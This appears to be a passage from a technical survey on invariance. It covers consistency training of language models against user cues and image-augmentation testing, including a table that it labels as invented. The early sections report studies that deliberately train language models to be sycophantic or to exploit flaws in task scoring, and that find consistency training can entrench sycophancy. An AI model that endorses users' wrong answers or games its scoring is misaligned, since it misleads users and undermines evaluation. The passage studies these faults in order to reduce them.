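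The cue's position mattered just as much. With the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence on either model, and BCT made Llama more likely to follow it. Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. When Gupta and colleagues put the training cues in four different positions, BCT also worked on cues at the end of the prompt. But on Llama this halved BCT's benefit for cues at the front, so a wider set again had a drawback.

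A cue's strength can be measured as the share of correct answers it overturns in the untrained model. Late cues might simply be stronger, so Gupta and colleagues compared cues of similar strength in different positions. On Llama, ACT still removed 82% of the influence of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% for cues placed after them. This measure of strength shows how susceptible the model is to a cue, but not whether the cue should affect the answer, just as an image classifier's errors don't show where a digit's true label changes.

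Some of BCT's effect comes from further training on the model's own answers rather than from the cues. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained the models on the same saved replies without the cues. On Gemma, this alone achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in how often the models followed the trained cue. On Llama, it made the models follow cues more often. An engineer who leaves out this control may wrongly credit the effect of the further training to the prompt pairs.

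### When the user is right

A suggested answer is irrelevant only if the user is right no more often than chance. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests the second. If the user's errors are spread evenly over the other options, Bayes' rule raises the second option to 75% and lowers the first to 19%. If the user is right 25% of the time, which is chance for four options, the probabilities do not change.

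In the training data of Gupta and colleagues, the cue was right for 239 of the 1,213 questions (20%), so ignoring it was close to the best policy there. The same cue from a specialist deserves more weight, but nothing in the training teaches the model to distinguish the two cases.

Gupta and colleagues tested how training affects whether models follow correct suggestions, using questions that the models had answered wrongly without a cue. Before the answer options, they suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half of the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two rates fell by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the four methods, neither model showed any sign of retaining correct suggestions better than wrong ones. In individual cases, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from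 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

This is excessive invariance, as adversarial training produced in digit classifiers, but it is less clearly a fault in the language models. People could see that an altered 3 had become a 5, whereas the models did not know the answers and received suggestions without reasons, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad. The experiment shows that training lowered their trust in users generally. It does not establish whether they would also disregard a calculation or document that supports the user, which would be a more serious fault. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the risk that models may learn to ignore too much.

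Changing the training targets did not make BCT selective. Gupta and colleagues had decided to call a method selective if it reduced the following of correct suggestions at most half as much as the following of wrong ones. One variant of BCT shifted the saved answers towards the suggestion by Bayes' rule, assuming a user who is right 80% of the time. Another used the true answers to correct a saved reply whenever the suggestion was right. On Gemma, the ratio of the two reductions was 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 for the first variant and 1.06 for the second, and both variants gave less protection against wrong suggestions than ordinary BCT.

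Rewarding correct answers directly may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 reinforcement learning experiment in which half of the cues were right and the model earned rewards for correct answers, whether or not the user's cue helped. Models trained this way still performed well when the cue was right. The approach needs questions with known answers, a requirement that consistency training was meant to avoid.

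### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training copies the model's errors along with its correct answers. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, only 45% of Gemma's saved answers and 53% of Llama's were correct. When the user suggested the right answer, the saved answer disagreed with it in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama. In those cases, training rewarded the model for giving its own wrong answer instead of accepting the correct suggestion.

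A copied error can also be a habit, such as sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to greatest common divisor problems and the model confirmed them. The trained models also confirmed wrong answers. Africa and Mani then applied consistency training to these models and measured the change.

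ACT made the models more sycophantic in 18 of 20 runs, by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised sycophancy by 10.0 points, but seven of its 20 runs showed no increase, and the result could be due to chance. Both methods greatly reduced another induced fault, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. ACT reduced it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to the models they started with. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose replies to plain prompts are usually sound, whereas Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even in reply to plain prompts. This explanation is plausible but not fully worked out. In their example pair, the plain prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so the model has no opinion to endorse. Any sycophancy would have to take another form, perhaps the formulaic praise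 they noticed in sycophantic replies.

The starting model also mattered in a second comparison. Across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models, which are trained only to continue text, but hardly changed in the versions trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means first and retesting the model after consistency training.

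Filtering the saved replies also helps. Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model already refused when asked plainly, because otherwise they might have trained it to be consistently unsafe. Filtering works when a bad reply is easy to recognise. For a difficult factual question, it requires the correct answer, and a developer who has that answer could train the model on it directly.

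### Consistency as an objective

Pres and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should optimise consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, and a reply that leans towards the user's view can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a different user. They write the comparison as a function $\phi$, which is 0 when two replies stand in the required relation and −1 when they don't. Training then maximises

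$$J(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) \right],$$

where $J$ is the ordinary objective and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. A model that contradicts itself on a fifth of the pairs has an average $\phi$ of −0.2. Computing $\phi$ often requires no correct answers, which is attractive if, as Pres and colleagues believe, developers are running out of new text to train on while faults like sycophancy persist.

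The term $J$ is essential, because a model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent. Gupta and colleagues saw a mild form of this in Gemma, which, after rate matching, answered D to 54% of questions without a cue. That preference accounted for much of its apparent resistance to new kinds of cue.

Detecting sycophancy on questions with known answers also doesn't require a comparison, since endorsing 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong by itself. The case for consistency is strongest on questions whose answers nobody knows, but copied errors are also hardest to notice there. The findings of Africa and Mani therefore count most heavily against the method where it would be most useful.

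When new information should change an answer, Pres and colleagues propose equivariance, in which the reply changes in step with the prompt. For example, a model that learns that Meiji was an emperor of modern Japan should then reject the claim that his era was feudal. The designer must therefore decide, for each pair of prompts, whether the answer should stay the same or change. For the sum 2 + 2, the designer could pair the plain question with a version that states a preference for 5 and require the same answer, then pair it with a version that adds "in base 3" and require a different one. A model that ignores all added text would fail on the second pair.

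## Testing a trained model for too little and too much invariance

Image classifiers also need both kinds of test pair: some in which the altered image keeps its true label and some in which the label changes. A test that can fail a model in both directions takes six measurements:

1. Accuracy on unaltered images, separately for each class.
2. Accuracy under random transformations from the training range, with one draw per image.
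3. Accuracy under the most damaging transformation that a search can find for each image, with a grid or the worst of many draws.
4. Accuracy just outside the trained range, for example at 31 to 45 degrees after training on rotations of up to 30.
5. Accuracy under transformations that training never used, such as fog.
6. Answers to edited images whose true label has changed.

Measurements 2 to 5 reuse the original labels, so people first have to check that those labels are still correct for a sample of the transformed images. The tester should also write down the pass marks before taking any measurements.

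### No errors in 300 draws

Suppose a model makes no errors on 300 different test images, each rotated once at random. If its error rate under random rotations is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is 0.0099, so the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ images without an error, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. Three errors in 300 images would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

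Each draw has to use a different image because errors cluster on fragile images. Ten rotations of each of 30 images may give little more information than 30 draws, which give an upper limit of 9.5% on the error rate. If the 300 images are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has 30 images, so its limit is also 9.5%. Showing that every class has an error rate below 1% takes about 3,000 images.

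Testing each class separately also produces false alarms. With ten tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a model with no weak class still has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. A class that fails needs a second test on new images before anyone changes the pipeline.

None of these figures bounds the worst-case error. A model that errs on every image at 0.5% of the allowed angles has a 22% chance of making no errors in the 300 draws.

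### Similar accuracy, different invariance

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 images both before and after a rotation. The rotation may have changed no answers, or it may have turned 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones. The tester should therefore count how many answers change, as well as measuring accuracy.

The probabilities behind an answer can change a lot even when the answer doesn't. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, measure this with an *invariance score*. For a set of $t$ transformations, one of which leaves the image unaltered, they compute it in three steps:

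1. Take test images of one class and make all $t$ versions of each.
2. For each version, find the $t$ versions in this pool with the most similar model outputs, counting the version itself.
3. Compute the share of these that come from the same original image, and average it.

The score is 1 if the outputs for each image's versions are closer to one another than to the outputs for any other image of the class. The lowest possible score is $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of versions of each image. The table shows results for MNIST digits rotated clockwise by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, so $t$ is 5 and the minimum is 0.2. The penalty is the squared distance between the logits for the original and the rotated digit.

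| Training | Unaltered | Average of five angles | Worst of five angles | 15 and 30 degrees anticlockwise | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 99.2% | 74.1% | 29.6% | 89.1% | 0.21 |
| Copies at 60 degrees | 98.8% | 97.8% | 93.4% | 87.1% | 0.56 |
| Copies at 60 degrees, with penalty | 99.3% | 98.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Most damaging angle | 94.7% | 98.3% | 94.1% | 59.8% | 0.63 |
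| Most damaging angle, with penalty | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 0.89 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a network's outputs vary. The last two networks differ by one point in average accuracy, but their invariance scores are 0.63 and 0.89. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to training on copies at 60 degrees raised the score from 0.62 to 0.85, while clean accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.2%.

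However, a low score doesn't always mean that the answers vary. In an experiment with blurred textures, one network had an accuracy of 9.8% on every test, which is the share of zeros among the MNIST test digits. It evidently classified every image as "0", so its answers were perfectly invariant, but its score was 0.28. When the outputs for a whole class are nearly identical, the closest ones come from the same original image only by chance.

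The score can't detect excessive invariance either, because it compares each image only with others of the same original class. Treating a 6 as a 6 even after the transformation has turned it into a 9 can raise a model's score.

### Just outside the trained range

In the table, the network trained on the most damaging clockwise angle reached only 59.8% on digits tilted slightly the other way, almost 30 points below the network trained without augmentation. Training only on the most damaging copies may have left it with too few upright digits, since its accuracy on upright digits also fell. Adding the penalty to this training gave the best result in the table on digits tilted slightly the other way.

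Wang and colleagues found a similar drop on CIFAR-10. Their best network was 88.7% accurate at 30 degrees clockwise, an angle used in training, but 48.5% accurate at 30 degrees anticlockwise, which was not used. A network with some rotation equivariance built in was less accurate at the trained angle (73.2%) but more accurate at the untrained one (63.2%). Accuracy can also drop between trained angles. A network trained on upright pictures and copies rotated by 60 degrees was 81% accurate on upright pictures and 79% accurate at 60 degrees, but 60% accurate at 30 degrees, so the test should include angles between those used in training.

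In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls beyond the training range. They used digits on a checkerboard background and left out the 9s because rotated 6s resemble them. A small network trained on rotations of 0, 36 and 72 degrees in both directions was 74% to 79% accurate at those angles, but about 31% accurate at 108 degrees. Another network, trained on vertical shifts of up to 4 pixels, was at least 78% accurate within that range and about 50% or less at 6 pixels.

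Their alternative learns an operation on the network's internal representation that mimics a 36-degree rotation. Repeating the operation covers angles that were absent from training. At test time, the program applies the operation that would undo each possible rotation and keeps the result closest to a stored set of reference digits. This method classified 85% to 89% of digits correctly at every angle. Dinh and Deny caution that nobody has yet shown such methods to work beyond the trained range on large, complex data sets.

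Augmentation can fall short of built-in invariance even when training covers a full group of transformations. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a two-layer network trained with this full augmentation missed a target that a network with built-in invariance reached. The augmented network did as well as the invariant one when it also averaged its outputs over all the transformations at test time. Averaging over every rotation wouldn't suit digit recognition, because the model could no longer tell 6s from 9s.

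A drop outside the range is a fault only if the true label still holds there.

### What ImageNet models learn to ignore

Photographs of the same class already differ in lighting and position, so a model can learn some invariance without augmentation. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, measured it from the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. If $d$ is the distance between the lists for an image and its transformed version, and $b$ is the typical distance between two different images, invariance is

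$$\frac{b - d}{b}.$$

It is 0.8, for example, when $d = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$. They compared a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer before and after training on ImageNet, and with and without the standard random crops and flips.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes of appearance such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and shear. Crops and flips added a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to changes of scale, although random crops change both position and scale. Random crops still raised the ResNet's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, so that gain alone does not show that the network learned to ignore scale.

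Bouchacourt and colleagues attribute most of the invariance to variation in the photographs themselves. To find out how photographs of the same class differ, they transformed one and checked whether its representation moved closer to another's. No single transformation did this for every class. The best transformation for each class increased similarity by 3.4% on average, and 78% of these best transformations changed appearance rather than geometry. Rotation was the best transformation for textiles such as velvet and wool, which have no standard orientation. Training had mostly increased invariance to the kinds of change that ranked highly in this search.

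This evidence is a correlation, and both measurements rely on networks trained on ImageNet, so they aren't fully independent. The finding that augmentation adds little also covers only crops and flips, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' networks became much more robust to rotations after training on rotated images. Still, a model may pass a brightness test because its training photographs varied in brightness, but fail on a class whose photographs all had the same lighting, so the test also needs results for each class.

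A network that outlines objects should be equivariant rather than invariant, so a tester has to transform the correct outline together with the photograph before comparing it with the output. *SEIS* measured such a network with and without training on shifted and rotated images. In an early layer of the part that rebuilds the outline, this training raised the equivariance score from 0.44 to 0.63, while invariance stayed fairly low.

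### When the test resembles the training

ImageNet-C is a widely used robustness benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to ImageNet photographs. Researchers usually remove these corruptions from their training augmentations to keep the test fair. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that removing them isn't enough. Networks trained on shifts and other geometric changes did better on motion blur, even though blur was not one of the training augmentations. The augmentation program blended several shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like blur.

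To measure such resemblance, they describe each transformation by the average change it makes to a network's internal features. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption to the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic transformations, and for 12 of the 15 corruptions, applied to CIFAR-10 images, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. A few similar examples are enough to help. When the training images were a mix of some with impulse noise and some with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of them had impulse noise.

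They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for a network trained with only standard augmentation. The table shows error rates. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and AugMix blends chains of simple transformations.

| Added augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar corruptions |
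|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses seven eighths of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix loses two fifths. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. The choice of corruptions still matters a lot. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than standard augmentation.

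Models trained on images from the web have a similar problem even without deliberate augmentation. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with distortions like those in ImageNet-C. They designed six distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C scored very differently on these.

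The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on the new distortions. But Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess, and they showed each picture for 2.5 seconds. Where even people looking carefully can't identify the object, accuracy measures how well a model recovers the original label, not how well it agrees with people.

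### From one class to another

A network that recognises nine digits at every angle may not recognise the tenth at an angle missing from that digit's training examples. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three kinds of network on digits at eight angles, 45 degrees apart, but left out the upright examples of one digit. All three did much worse on the omitted upright examples than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help.

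Accuracy on the missing digits improved when the training angles were closer together. The theory, which treats very wide networks as kernel classifiers, attributes this to similarity between images. An upright 5 may look more like another upright digit than like a 5 turned by 45 degrees. If training includes 5s turned by 10 degrees, the network can recognise an upright 5 by its resemblance to them, without learning anything general about rotation. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture.

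Augmentation avoids this gap when it applies the same rotations to every class. The gap can return when the variation comes from the photographs, or when each class has its own range. An average over classes may hide it, so the tester should also report each class's accuracy under transformation.

### Edits that change the true label

The sixth measurement needs images edited so that people place them in a different class. The tester can turn a 6 upside down, for example, or have an artist repaint the feature that separates two bird species. People then label the edited images without seeing the originals, as in the experiment with altered digits by Tramèr and colleagues, and the tester keeps the images that they agree belong to a new class. Some edits should be no larger than the changes that training taught the model to ignore, because the training range is most likely to have caused errors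 on edits of that size.

The results should give the shares of new, old and other answers separately. Only the old answers indicate excessive invariance, and their share needs a confidence interval too. Ten old answers in 100 edits are consistent with a rate from 5% to 18%. The share of new answers should be compared with the model's accuracy on ordinary images of the new class. If the model recognises only 80% of those, we can't expect it to do much better on edited ones.

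A tester can also use the model itself to search for invariances. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) evolves images whose internal representation differs from that of an original but which leave the response of a chosen output unit unchanged. In a vision transformer, changing the pixels directly gave much less interpretable images than changing the representation in deeper layers. If the "parrot" unit responds as before to an image that people call a pigeon, the search has found a case of excessive invariance. The search can't show how common such cases are.

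### Results for an invented model

The model and all the numbers in this table are invented. The model identifies ten bird species, two of which differ only in whether the bill is red or yellow. Training used rotations of up to 15 degrees and hue shifts of up to 20 degrees. The test set has 200 photographs of each species, and people confirmed the labels of the altered images.

| Measurement | Result | Pass mark | Verdict and next step |
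|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 94% overall, 81% for the yellow-billed species | 88% for every species | Fail: repeat the label audit of the hue range |
| Random rotations and hue shifts within the range | 93% | 92% | Pass |
| Most damaging combination on a grid | 71% | 85% | Fail: change the training method |
| Rotations of 16 to 25 degrees | 78% | 88% | Fail: reset the rotation range |
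| Darkened photographs, never used in training | 64% | 85% | Fail: revise the list of transformations |
| 100 yellow bills repainted red | 38% new species, 55% old species, 7% other | At most 10% old species | Fail: narrow the hue range |

Two of these failures probably have the same cause. The model misclassified 38 unaltered photographs of the yellow-billed species, 29 of them as the red-billed one, and its prediction usually stays the same when the bill is changed from yellow to red. Training on hue shifts seems to have made the model insensitive to bill colour. The engineer should narrow the hue range and then retest both species, in case there are now fewer errors on one but more on the other.

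The grid result is a reason to add a penalty on changed outputs or use worst-of-10 training, since the model does well under random draws from the same range. She should correct the hue range first, because searching a wrong range thoroughly does more harm. The wider rotations matter only if users tilt their cameras that far, which she can check by measuring the tilt in their photographs.

Once she adds darkening to the training pipeline, she can no longer use it to test the model on a transformation it hasn't trained on. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting transformations into validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. She could use darkening and blur while developing the model and keep fog for the final test, after checking that nothing in the pipeline produces pictures that look like fog.
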